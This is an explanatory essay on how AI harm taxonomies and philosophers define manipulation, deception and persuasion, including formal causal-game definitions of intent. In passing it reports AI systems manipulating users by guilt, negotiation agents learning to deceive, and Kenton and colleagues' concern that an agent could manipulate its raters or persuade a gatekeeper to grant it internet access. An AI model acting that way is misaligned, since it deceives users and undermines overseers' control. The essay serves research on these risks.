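# How AI assistant harm taxonomies define manipulation and persuasion harms

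## What a definition of manipulation has to decide

A harm taxonomy is a structured list of the ways a technology can hurt people. Researchers and companies have written many of them for language models, which generate the text in systems like ChatGPT, and for AI assistants, which converse with users and act on their behalf, usually by using a language model. Developers use these lists to decide what to prevent before release, and testers use them to decide what to look for and count. Nearly all of the lists include manipulation, but their definitions of it differ.

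That disagreement changes the results of tests. Suppose an assistant on a travel site tells a hesitating customer that only two rooms remain when the hotel is half empty. If the definition is based on technique, a tester can count that line as false urgency from the transcript alone. If it requires an intention to mislead, the tester first has to decide what a language model can intend, or look for the intention in the company that runs it. If it requires an effect, the tester has to find out from the customer whether the message changed the booking. Testers using different definitions could read the same conversations and report quite different rates of manipulation without any of them making a mistake.

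### The vocabulary of influence

Influence is the broadest term, and it need not be deliberate. A colleague who always stays late, for example, influences the others. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), a law-review article on advertising, gig work and elections, distinguishes narrower kinds of influence using the example of a car-dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work longer hours. She can argue that shoppers stay out later in summer, so late shifts will bring more commission. This is rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts and sound reasons. She can threaten to fire them, which is coercion because it leaves them no acceptable alternative. If she makes that threat without the power to fire anyone, it is deception because it causes a false belief.

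In its loosest sense, manipulation is influence that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning. Writers disagree about most of the conditions they add to that definition. In one example of manipulation without any falsehood, a couple is disagreeing at home when one partner quietly mentions something unrelated that the other still feels guilty about, and the guilt weakens the other's resolve.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a taxonomy written largely at Google DeepMind, adds exploitation, which means taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. The manager would exploit a salesman if she underpaid him because she knew he could not afford a month without wages.

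Researchers define persuasion differently. Susser and colleagues reserve the word for rational persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues use it for any influence on belief or action that the person could in theory resist, which includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. The wider sense is useful because someone can persuade by good and bad means together. In their example, a fitness coach cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames his client about her body in the same session.

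### Four elements

Definitions of manipulation differ in which of four elements they require. The first is the influencer's intent. The second is covertness, meaning that the target does not see the influence or its purpose. The third is a mechanism that bypasses the target's reasoning. The fourth is an effect on the target, which may be a changed belief, a loss of autonomy or material harm.

Suppose Ruth wants her flatmate Sam to renew their lease, but Sam is inclined to move out. He still feels bad about having forgotten her birthday. The evening before he has to decide, Ruth mentions the birthday lightly, as if it had nothing to do with the flat, and Sam signs out of guilt. Most people would probably call this manipulation, and it has all four elements: Ruth means to sway Sam, he does not notice her doing it, a forgotten birthday is no reason to rent a flat, and he makes a decision he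 would not otherwise have made.

Without that intention, Ruth might mention the birthday only because an old photograph has come up on her phone. Sam would still feel the same guilt and sign the same lease. Under an intent-based definition, nobody has manipulated him, but a definition based on mechanism or effect would treat both cases the same way.

Or suppose Ruth openly tells Sam that he owes her for forgetting her birthday and should sign, and she means it. Sam sees exactly what she is doing and signs anyway. If manipulation has to be covert, Ruth has only pressured him.

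Influence can also be hidden without disrupting the person's reasoning. Ruth asks a mutual friend to send Sam an accurate comparison of local rents without revealing that the idea was hers, and Sam works out that moving would cost more than he thought. This is manipulation under a definition that requires only hidden influence, but not under a mechanism-based one, because Sam's reasoning is sound.

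As for the effect, Sam might shrug off the hint and move out, in which case a definition that requires success finds only an attempt. Or he might sign and discover that the flat is the best bargain in the city. A definition that requires material harm then finds no manipulation, while one that protects cognitive autonomy, a person's capacity to form beliefs and make decisions through their own reasoning, still does. (AI taxonomies call damage of that sort process harm, and keep outcome harm for what follows from the changed belief or act.)

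A 2023 text of the European Union's proposed AI law, quoted by El-Sayed and colleagues, combines covertness, intention, lost autonomy and material harm in one sentence. It would ban AI systems that use techniques "beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones, where these impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban would apply whether distorting behaviour is the technique's objective or only its effect, and the sentence does not explain what "manipulative" means.

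### The dispute over covertness

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, and they argue for this by contrasting it with coercion. Someone who acts at gunpoint knows what is happening and can explain afterwards why she gave in, but a manipulated person cannot, because someone else's purposes shaped her decision without her noticing. She therefore loses authorship of her own act.

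They illustrate this with two stories about a martini lover who ought not to drink. In the first, her friends parade martinis in front of her until she gives in. She knew what they were doing and could weigh it, so they have not manipulated her. In the second, different friends, who know she worries about her weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she decides not to drink. The decision is better by her own standards, but on this account the friends have still manipulated her. By the same reasoning, Ruth manipulates Sam with her accurate rent figures, but not when she openly calls in the debt for the birthday.

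The secrecy has to be intentional. The argument is that people expect some causes of their choices to lie outside their awareness, but they do not expect others to interfere with their decisions on purpose. Manipulators often exploit a weakness or target a particular person, but neither is strictly necessary. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, a shorter paper by the same three authors (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), includes the exploitation of vulnerabilities in its definition of online manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a very similar definition.

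The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubted that anyone could say how much of an influence has to be in the open. For example, must a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets also explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser and colleagues reply that the average person can guess roughly why the pictures are there. The influence would be covert if the alcohol lobby had paid officials to print them in order to turn smokers into drinkers.

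They also call manipulation a "success concept", meaning that influence counts as manipulation only if it actually affects the target's decision-making. Deception works the same way, since someone who doesn't believe a lie hasn't been deceived. Proving that the influence had an effect requires evidence about both parties, which is often unavailable. So they turn to "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. This makes testing much easier, because a tester can judge an expected effect without having to find the target.

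Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2021, often cited as 2022) denies that manipulation must be covert. It gives five counterexamples, some of them from earlier philosophers. A father who does not want his daughter to visit New York repeats all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels. An employee drinks in front of a rival for promotion who is a recovering alcoholic, offers her drinks and makes no secret of why, until she relapses. An expert in online marketing recognises the baby-product advertisements that multiply as her thirtieth birthday approaches and tries to ignore them, but starts to doubt her choice not to have children. The other two concern wartime propaganda that exploited racial distrust among American soldiers, and a Twitter user who knows that the people she follows are playing on her emotions.

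Susser and colleagues had already considered guilt trips and the alcoholic and reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that either the target could not resist, which makes it coercion, or she could have resisted but did not, and so acted on bad reasons. The cases alone therefore settle little, but ordinary usage leans toward Klenk's view. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with a list of ten everyday tactics that includes nagging, guilt trips and emotional blackmail, all of which are rather hard for the target to miss.

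Klenk also gives an argument that does not depend on intuitions about cases. If manipulation must stay hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride has not manipulated him if the buyer sees through it. Whether manipulation took place would depend on the target's alertness, or on luck. A target who could have noticed would seem to share the blame, and policymakers would have an excuse to educate the public when they ought to restrain the manipulators. This seems right about manipulation in the success sense. It applies less to "manipulative practices", which are defined by what a reasonable person should expect and so remain manipulative even if one alert buyer notices. Klenk grants that a weaker thesis, which defines manipulation as attempted hidden influence, would avoid the problem, but he says that some defenders of covertness, including Susser and colleagues, reject it.

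Overt manipulation is probably the more pressing worry for AI assistants. When a chatbot responds to a user's goodbye by writing how lonely it will be, it is openly appealing to guilt. A tester who defines manipulation as covert would have to exclude this message, unless the company's interest in a longer conversation counts as the hidden part.

### Influence that bypasses or counters reason

Bioethicists took up manipulation while asking when a patient's consent is valid. Their standard scheme, from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, classed all influence between rational persuasion and coercion as manipulation. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, objected that this definition is far too broad. Under it, a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture would be manipulating her students, and a husband who flatters his wife to cheer her up after a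 bad day would be manipulating her.

She dropped the label and called most of this middle ground "nonargumentative influence", with two subtypes. Reason-bypassing influence avoids a person's reasoning, often without the person noticing, as when a surgeon quotes an operation's survival rate instead of its mortality rate so that the patient will consent. Reason-countering influence works against reasoning by stirring up feelings or desires or by applying social pressure, and the person is often well aware of it. Social norms can influence people in either way. Someone who hears that 86% of people wear seat belts may buckle up without knowing why, but an employee whose boss announces a day for wearing "I got my flu shot" stickers feels the pressure and knows its source.

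The pair suits a mechanism-based definition well, because it covers both Ruth's sly hint and her open demand. But Blumenthal-Barby did not offer it as a list of wrongs. Whether an influence of either type threatens autonomy depends, she argues, on whether it blocks or burdens the person's options, whether the person is aware of it and of how it works, and what she would think of it if she knew. The relationship counts too. Few customers mind a shop display that draws the eye to the expensive goods, while patients expect their doctors to give them reasons. (Which of the two an assistant more resembles is a question its users might answer differently from its makers.)

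El-Sayed and colleagues present her two subtypes as types of manipulation, a label she had removed because it is morally loaded. Her account describes how influence works, so a taxonomy that draws on it needs another basis for judging that influence harmful.

### Manipulation as a wrong in itself

El-Sayed and colleagues get that judgement from Noggle's encyclopedia entry, which they cite for the view that manipulation is pro tanto wrong, meaning that it is wrong in itself but other considerations can outweigh that wrong. In one of Noggle's examples, a friend is about to send a text that would rekindle an abusive relationship. Manipulating her into putting the phone down may be justified, but reasoning with her would still have been better, so something counted against the manipulation even though it did her good. If that is correct, a taxonomy can list manipulation as a harm even when nothing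 bad follows from it.

Noggle is more cautious than the citation suggests. His 2022 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the pro tanto view as one of several. A rival view holds that manipulation is only prima facie wrong, meaning that it is presumed wrong but that some situations, perhaps including bluffing in poker, cancel the presumption entirely. If an assistant bluffs in a game the user asked it to play, the bluff is a wrong that the fun must outweigh on the pro tanto view, but it may not be wrong at all on the prima facie view. Marcia Baron combines the two views, holding that the presumption sometimes lapses and that other considerations can outweigh it when it doesn't. The entry's 2026 revision adds Shlomo Cohen's claim that manipulation is not even typically bad, given how much of it smooths ordinary social life.

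Philosophers also disagree about what makes manipulation wrong. Susser and colleagues say it is the loss of autonomy. Sarah Buss disputes this, arguing that the target of manipulation still makes her own choice, and that self-governing people would not rationally reject all manipulation, since courtship, for example, involves a good deal of it. Defenders of the autonomy view can answer that false beliefs and pressure make people worse at achieving the goals they chose for themselves, which is a kind of lost autonomy.

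### When the influencer is a machine

In the cases that Susser and colleagues discuss, a company or a political campaign intends the manipulation and uses technology to carry it out. An AI assistant may sway a user with a sentence that no person wrote or foresaw, and people disagree about whether the system itself intends anything.

Even when the manipulator is human, it is doubtful that manipulation requires intention. Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Baron's argument that it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it. The entry also describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts are an attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Small children also manipulate their parents before they can form the complicated plans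 that some theories require.

Noggle then imagines an algorithm that tries out different content, notifications and layouts on a platform and keeps whatever raises some target, such as purchases or time spent. It could easily end up using influences that anyone would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. One response is that manipulation needs no intention, but then Ruth would count as a manipulator because of the photograph on her phone. Another is to require intention and conclude that the algorithm manipulates no one, whatever happens to its users. Some philosophers keep the strict sense for people and say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or exert "manipulation-like" influence. Others might blame a designer who took too little care to keep the system from using manipulative methods, but they would then have to say how much care is enough. In 2022 and 2023, researchers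 who wanted to apply the word to the system itself proposed formal definitions of intent that an AI system could meet.

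## Manipulation in DeepMind's 2021 language-model risk taxonomy

DeepMind's *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, December 2021) sorts 21 risks into six areas: discrimination and toxic language, information hazards (harm from true information, such as a leaked home address), misinformation, malicious uses, harms from conversing with a human-like system, and broader economic and environmental harms. It classifies eleven of the risks as "observed" and ten as "anticipated". Researchers still had to establish how likely the anticipated risks were and when they would matter. The MIT AI Risk Repository later built on this taxonomy.

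*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* never defines manipulation. The word appears in four of the six risk areas, with a slightly different meaning in each. It is missing from the one-page overview table, where "fraud, scams and more targeted manipulation" becomes fraud and impersonation scams, and "exploiting user trust, nudging or manipulation" becomes obtaining private information. Readers who have only a minute are directed to this table, and they would probably conclude that manipulation was not among the listed risks.

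Four of the taxonomy's 23 authors had helped write a definition of manipulation nine months earlier, in a paper that the taxonomy cites several times.

### A definition without intent

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) is about accidents involving "language agents", machine-learning systems that can act only by producing text. It considers what such systems might do if a designer gives them the wrong data, training process or goal. It excludes deliberate misuse by people, so it covers only manipulation that no person planned.

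For deception they borrowed a definition from the study of animal communication. The biologists Searcy and Nowicki call a signal deceptive when it meets three conditions:

1. The receiver registers something, Y, from the signaller.
2. The receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant that X is the case.
3. X is not the case.

A bird engages in functional deception if it gives the call that means "hawk" when there is no hawk and eats what the others drop as they flee, even if it has no idea what they believe. Intentional deception requires the signaller to mean to cause a false belief. Kenton and colleagues chose the functional kind because testers can then identify deception without attributing intent to an AI system, which is difficult with existing systems and may remain so with future ones.

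DeepMind changed Searcy and Nowicki's definition of deception in one way, by including withholding information. Searcy and Nowicki leave it out because most studies of animal signals concern rivals, which nobody expects to cooperate, whereas people do want cooperation from an AI system.

The requirement that the signaller benefit separates deception from error. If an agent makes a false statement and gains nothing from the response, it has made a mistake. The paper suggests measuring the gain by the agent's training objective, meaning whether the human's response brings it a higher reward or a lower loss (the error score that training tries to reduce). If the agent seems to have acquired a different goal during training, testers could infer that goal from its behaviour in unfamiliar situations and use it instead. The requirement is practical, because errors have many causes, including chance,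 and developers may never eliminate them all, but they do control what the agent gains from. A white lie still counts as deception, because it makes no difference whether the human also gains.

The definition of manipulation follows the same pattern. It starts from cases in which the human wants to do A and the agent "wants" the human to do B. The agent might flatter the human, make them feel guilty, make them doubt their own judgement or threaten to stop talking to them. The definition follows Noggle's encyclopedia entry, which describes three theories of what such tactics have in common. On the first, manipulation bypasses rational deliberation, but it is unclear what counts as bypassing. On the second, it is trickery that puts the target into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or a misplaced emotion, but this leaves out charm, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. On the third,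 it is a form of pressure, but this leaves out some kinds of trickery.

Kenton and colleagues accept all three as alternatives. On their definition an agent's communication is manipulative if the human registers something from the agent and responds in a way that benefits it, and if the response results from any of these causes:

- The communication has bypassed the human's rational deliberation.
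- The human has adopted a faulty mental state.
- The human is under pressure, because the agent will impose a cost on them for not doing what it says.

Manipulation again does not require intent, and the paper cites Baron's argument about human manipulators in support. The definition is based partly on mechanism, since it lists three ways for the influence to work, and partly on effect, since the human has to respond. A guilt trip that the human ignores does not count as manipulation.

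Suppose developers train an assistant to keep conversations going, and it answers a user's goodbye by writing that it will be lonely. The user feels guilty and stays for another ten minutes. This meets the definition of manipulation, although neither the developers nor, as far as anyone can tell, the assistant meant to cause guilt. If the assistant's training had never favoured long conversations, the same message with the same result would count as an error. The benefit condition therefore partly takes the place of intent in other definitions, because it separates influence that the training encourages from incidental influence. The condition can be hard to apply because a model that has finished training no longer earns rewards, so "benefit" presumably has to mean what the training objective would have rewarded.

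The paper acknowledges that its definition may be too broad. It could cover graphic pictures of the harm done by smoking, a sad story, or a joke that relies on a brief false belief. The paper accepts this breadth on the grounds that, for safety, it is better to know about each case. It takes no position on whether manipulation is always wrong. Its main concerns are that an agent might manipulate the people who rate its answers into giving it better ratings, or persuade a human gatekeeper to grant it access to the internet or to physical machinery.

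### Four places for manipulation

Weidinger and colleagues did not adopt this definition, and the role of intent changes from one part of their taxonomy to another.

In the taxonomy's example of manipulation under information hazards, a user asks a model which members of parliament would be most likely to accept a bribe. A model that could infer this from voting records would allow "more targeted manipulation of individuals". The model's answer is accurate. The user has the harmful intent, and a person carries out any manipulation that follows. Other harms in this area need no bad intent. For example, revealing a diagnosis can distress a patient even if neither the designer nor the user meant any harm. Bribery is a strange example of manipulation, because a politician who takes a bribe knows what the other person is offering and why, and the money doesn't impair the politician's reasoning.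 "Manipulation" here seems to mean little more than getting someone to do something improper.

Under misinformation, the taxonomy lists "misinforming, deceiving or manipulating a person" among the possible harms but does not explain how manipulating differs from the other two. According to the taxonomy, output that "causes a false belief in a user" may be best understood as deception, and it threatens personal autonomy. This defines deception by its effect on the user. In one invented exchange, a model tells a user that people drive on the right in the UK. By this definition, the model has deceived the user if the user believes the claim, even though the model was only producing a likely sequence of words.

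The passage cites Kenton and colleagues but leaves out their condition that the deception benefit the model. By Kenton and colleagues' standard, the answer about British roads would be an error rather than deception, unless the user's false belief somehow served the model's objective. Without the condition, nearly every mistake that a user believes counts as deception. The only exclusion, in a footnote, is for nonsensical outputs, on the grounds that they are unlikely to make anyone believe anything. Defining deception by its effect also means that greater accuracy can increase the danger. The taxonomy suggests that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people will rely on it more heavily and its remaining mistakes will have more serious consequences.

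False information can also change what people do. In another invented exchange, a user who keeps fighting with his wife asks for advice, and the model cites a fabricated study in which "physical escalation" helps most couples. The text describes this risk as "leading" users to unethical or illegal acts, while the overview table uses "nudging". The authors consider it especially harmful when, as in this example, the user had no intention of hurting anyone.

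The taxonomy separates misinformation from malicious use by human intent. Misinformation is false information without an explicit intent to mislead, while disinformation is false information that someone created in order to mislead. If a model wrongly tells a customer that her bank is about to fail, that is misinformation. The same claim becomes disinformation, which the taxonomy classifies as malicious use, if a speculator has the model write a thousand versions of it to move the bank's share price.

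"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" includes manipulation in the title of one entry under malicious uses, alongside fraud and scams. Weidinger et al. give the example of an email in which a model poses as a relative and tries to extract bank details while discussing a birthday present. They also describe a more elaborate method, in which someone trains a model on the victim's past messages until it imitates how the victim writes, tries out different messages on this simulation, and sends the real person whichever one got the desired response. They compare this to a technique for attacking neural networks, in which the attacker builds a similar network, finds inputs that fool it, and uses them on the real target. They mention election campaigns as one possible use, and say that such targeting would increase an existing threat to people's autonomy.

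In this account, the manipulator is a person with a clear aim. The account does not specify that the message must be false or work by anything other than good reasons. A campaign could use the simulation to discover that a voter responds best to accurate figures on hospital waiting times. This would apparently still count as targeted manipulation, though many philosophers would call it rational persuasion with unusually intrusive preparation.

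The risk area on human-computer interaction comes closest to what people now mean by manipulation by an AI assistant. In its example, a user asks what to cook for dinner, and the assistant replies that it depends on the user's mood and asks how they are feeling. The answer is private information, which a company could use for surveillance or to make a product more addictive. "Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" cites a study in which people disclosed more to a chatbot that seemed human than to one that seemed like a machine. It adds that either party to a conversation can influence what the other thinks or does by choosing the topics or framing the question, and that the other may not notice.

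### Lack of intent as a hazard

The taxonomy's closest thing to a test for manipulative influence follows its discussion of mood and dinner. Weidinger and colleagues write that nudging can present an ethical and safety hazard where it is "opaque to the user, unintended, or leads to harm". Any one of these conditions is enough, so a nudge can be hazardous even if the user sees it plainly. Susser and colleagues, by contrast, count influence as manipulation only if it is hidden.

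The word "unintended" reverses the usual role of intent. Under an intent-based definition, Ruth did not manipulate Sam, because she mentioned the birthday by accident. Under this test, the lack of intent is itself a reason to worry about an influence. The taxonomy does not specify whose intention is meant or why its absence matters, but the most likely reading is the developer's intention. If a grocery company sets up its assistant to suggest expensive ingredients first, critics can ask the company to justify that. If the assistant does the same because of some quirk in its training, nobody has chosen the influence and there may be nobody watching for it. This explanation is an inference, though it fits the work on accidents by Kenton and colleagues, which the sentence cites.

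Taken literally, the test also covers a harmless, accidental nudge in plain sight, such as listing quick recipes before slow ones. The taxonomy states only that such nudging "can" present a hazard, which leaves room for judgement and makes the test hard to use for counting cases.

A footnote defines nudging in two ways. It first quotes Thaler and Sunstein, for whom a nudge is any feature of the way choices are presented that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. It then offers, as a simpler version, Hausman and Welch's phrase about the "use of flaws in human judgment and choice" to influence people. This second version defines nudging by its mechanism rather than its effect, so it requires a flaw to exploit. Under Thaler and Sunstein's definition, putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is a nudge whatever the psychology behind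 it.

The evidence that an agent could learn such tactics comes from a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues, in which two agents negotiated in ordinary language. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for reaching their goals. Weidinger and colleagues quote the result that the agents learned to deceive "without any explicit human design, simply by trying to achieve their goals", and infer that conversational agents with more targeted training could learn to nudge or deceive people.

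The experiment indicates only that deception can appear without anyone designing it, provided that training rewards an outcome that deception helps to achieve. Misleading the other side often helps in a negotiation. Whether an assistant is in a similar position depends on what its developers reward, and a model trained only to predict the next word is not rewarded for winning negotiations. This may be why the taxonomy still lists the risk as "anticipated".

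The paper also uses this experiment as evidence for malicious use, which requires bad intent, unlike the other risk the experiment supports. The negotiating model planned ahead by simulating how the rest of the conversation might go, and a fraudster could use that technique to choose the message most likely to work on a victim.

### Reasons for the arrangement

"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" explains that it separates risks to make each one easier to address, but it does not explain its treatment of manipulation. Its clearest example concerns privacy. A model may reveal a private fact because it memorised the fact during training, or it may infer the same fact from patterns in other people's data. The person affected may see no difference, but the remedies differ. Better protection of the training data helps against memorisation, whereas developers may have to stop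 the model from making certain inferences to prevent the second kind of disclosure.

After presenting the taxonomy, the paper traces the risks to their origins to help readers find remedies. Misinformation originates partly in training, because it is easier to build a model that mirrors associations in language than one that represents whether statements are true. Malicious use originates in someone's intentional use of the model, and the remedies discussed include restricting access, responsible publication and regulation. But the paper notes that the origin of a risk is "not a direct guide" to the most effective remedy, since a measure further downstream may be easier to carry out.

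Manipulation probably appears in four places in the taxonomy because it has several causes. Closing a scammer's account does not change an assistant that has learned to keep people talking, and better training data will not stop the scammer. The arrangement is less helpful for measuring manipulation, because it gives testers no basis for deciding whether a list of bribable politicians, a wrong traffic rule and a question about someone's mood belong in the same count.

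"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" also explicitly excludes risks that depend on capabilities several years away, and refers readers to Kenton and colleagues, among others, for some of these. That may be why it does not discuss a system persuading a gatekeeper to let it past. Writing finished in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Most chatbots and voice assistants then in use did not run on large language models.

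"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" acknowledges that a user's intent is hard to judge. A satirist or a swindler could request an email in the voice of a famous journalist, and telling them apart may require detailed knowledge of the context. The paper presents this as an obstacle to detecting misuse, not as a reason for choosing any definition. But it also creates a problem for the paper's own categories, because the line between misinformation and disinformation depends on intent, which a tester often cannot determine from the transcript.

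### The 2022 revision

A shorter version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, by Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, appeared in June 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. It again lists 21 risks in six areas, but gives manipulation by conversational agents an entry separate from the one on private information.

The new entry starts from cognitive biases, the systematic errors in judgement that people commonly display in conversation. An agent might learn to trigger these biases, and the entry again cites the negotiation experiment as evidence that this is possible. According to the entry, this can happen even when users know the system is not a person, because people still respond socially to human-like chatbots. (The 2021 version made this point about overreliance.) The revised entry describes manipulation mainly by its mechanism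 and still does not define it.

The later version drops the three-part test for nudging, along with the suggestion that lack of intent adds to the hazard. It also drops the bribery example. The heading of the entry on fraud and scams still includes "targeted manipulation", but the text beneath it now covers impersonation, scam emails and cheating in exams, and no longer describes testing messages on a simulated victim.

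Weidinger and colleagues now specify that the user's intent is what matters for misinformation, which covers false, misleading or poor information that a model produces "without malicious intent of the user". They no longer list manipulation among the resulting harms, and they dropped the sentence that equated causing a false belief with deception. However, they still write of "unintentionally misinforming or deceiving a person", so deception still does not require intent.

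The paper does not explain these changes, and some may be cuts for length. It also reclassified disinformation from an anticipated risk in 2021 to an observed one, but kept manipulation in conversation as "anticipated". The paper outlines anticipated risks more briefly, without the separate discussions of evidence and mitigation that it gives to observed risks. The word "manipulation" still does not appear in the overview table.

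The new entry does say that an agent might deceive people "to achieve an overarching objective". This is close to the benefit condition in Kenton and colleagues, but the entry does not specify whether the objective is the one developers trained the agent on or one it acquired on its own.

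## Attempts to define intent for AI systems, 2022 to 2023

To decide whether an assistant deceived a user "to achieve an overarching objective", in the words of the 2022 taxonomy, an evaluator needs a way to identify that objective. In 2022 and 2023, several researchers tried to develop one without assuming that a language model has a mind. Others dropped the requirement of intent and defined deception or persuasion by their effect on the user's beliefs. Both approaches predate the taxonomy that El-Sayed and colleagues published in April 2024.

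### Four elements and how to test them

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked how a system might manipulate its users when its designers never meant it to. They set aside cases where people use AI to manipulate others. They described four elements that a definition of manipulation could include (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and looked for ways to test each, but did not settle on one definition.

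A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the system's reward, or lowers its loss, during training. For example, a recommender system trained to keep users watching may have an incentive to make their tastes more predictable. An evaluator can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, which maps the system's decisions, what they affect and the quantity that training maximises. The recommender has this incentive if a path runs from its decisions through users' tastes to the reward.

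This requires access to the training process. Kenton and colleagues had suggested using the training objective to judge whether a person's response benefits the agent, but Carroll and colleagues argue that the objective alone is not enough. A model can also learn to guilt-trip people by imitating the novels in its training data, and an evaluator who looked only at the objective of predicting the next word would miss that. Drawing the diagram is also hard, because it is often unclear what its boxes should represent, and nobody had yet drawn one for a language model.

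An incentive to manipulate doesn't prove manipulation, since the system may never learn the behaviour that training would reward. Carroll and colleagues therefore add intent, which they attribute to a system if its behaviour makes sense to an observer as the product of reasoning or planning about what that behaviour will do for some goal. They stress that this definition implies nothing about minds or moral status, and that designers remain responsible for what they build.

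Including intent in the definition of manipulation separates a pattern of behaviour from an accident. Many systems try out actions during training to discover what earns reward. Without an intent condition, a hidden and harmful action that a system tried once in this way would count as manipulation, which Carroll and colleagues consider too lax. However, researchers had not agreed how to measure intent. Two earlier proposals, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) and Ashton (2022), require the evaluator to know what the system values and what it expects its actions to cause, neither of which can be read directly from a language model. A more practical option is to change the circumstances and observe whether the system adjusts its behaviour to keep its influence over the person.

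Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they are aware of this can give misleading results, because they may misunderstand the system or say yes only because they were asked. An evaluator could instead measure how well people understand the system, for example by testing whether they can predict what it will do. It is still unclear whether covertness requires people not to know that a system is operating at all, how it makes decisions, or how its developers trained it.

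Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that someone who sees an influence and accepts it is being persuaded, while someone who sees it and doesn't accept it is being coerced. This fits poorly with a chatbot that responds to a goodbye by writing how lonely it will be. Even if the user sees the influence and doesn't accept it, the message isn't coercion, because the user can still close the window. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) used incentives, intent and covertness to interpret "purposefully" in the EU's proposed ban. It treats covertness as a useful proxy that sometimes backfires.

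To test for harm, an evaluator could ask whether the person would have been better off without the system's action, but that requires a baseline. Comparing users with their earlier selves doesn't work, because people change anyway, often for the better, as when they read the news. Some researchers instead estimate how users' preferences would have shifted without a recommender system. But "without a recommender system" could mean random posts, posts in order of date, a competitor's product or no platform at all, and choosing among these involves a value judgement. If users would have become more polarised on their own, their natural course may not be the right standard.

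Treating all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid having to judge which cases count, but it would also cover software that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn more. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users what they want from the system, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and later asking whether they approve of how they have changed. Companies would have to cooperate, and some profit when users stay longer than they wanted to.

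### Intention and deception in a causal game

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni and colleagues, 2023) gave formal definitions of belief, intention and deception in causal games. A causal game is a diagram of what each player decides, observes and gains, with probabilities attached. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definitions, which refer only to behaviour. For a signaller S, a target T and a proposition φ, they are:

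- An agent believes φ if it acts as it would after observing that φ is true, and would act differently after observing that φ is false. In symbols, D = D(φ) and D ≠ D(not-φ), where D is its actual decision.
- An agent intentionally causes an outcome if, were that outcome certain to happen anyway, the agent would be willing to switch to a different policy (a rule for choosing actions).
- S deceives T about φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes φ, φ is false, and S does not believe φ.

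A later paper by some of the same researchers, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, puts intention into symbols. Let EU(π) be the utility an agent expects from its policy π. Let EU(π′; Y) be what it would expect from an alternative policy π′ if the outcomes Y were fixed as they turn out under π. The agent intentionally causes Y if

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′; Y)

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the inequality. (The full definition also lets the outcomes be fixed only in some circumstances.) The second condition excludes side effects. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the money were coming anyway, he would leave the garage alone. If the car were doomed anyway, he would still light the fire. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

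Sahbane and colleagues illustrate deception with a war game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats, and T sees which before deciding whether to attack. T gains 1 for attacking a weak S or not attacking a strong one. S gains 2 if T doesn't attack. S also gains 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

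S does best by always defending, and T by attacking only if S retreats. A weak S that defends falsely signals strength and earns 2, whereas an honest retreat would bring an attack and earn 1. Averaged over both types, always defending is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9, and the honest policy of retreating when weak is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If T were certain not to attack, however, the honest policy would be worth 3. Because 2.9 ≤ 3, S intentionally causes T to hold back. T believes that S is strong, because T acts as it would if it had observed that S was strong, and would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak. A weak S does not believe that it is strong, so all the conditions for deception hold.

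The same signal can be innocent under different payoffs. In a variant that is not in the paper, S gains 1 for defending whether it is strong or weak, like a garrison under orders, and an attack by T doesn't change its payoff. A weak S still defends, and T draws the same false conclusion. But S gets 1 from always defending and 0.9 from the honest policy, whether or not T is certain to hold back. The inequality fails, so S has misled T without deceiving it. The table gives the payoffs for a weak signaller in both versions.

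| Weak signaller's action | Original payoffs | Original payoffs, attack ruled out | Altered payoffs | Altered payoffs, attack ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend (false signal) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Retreat (honest signal) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

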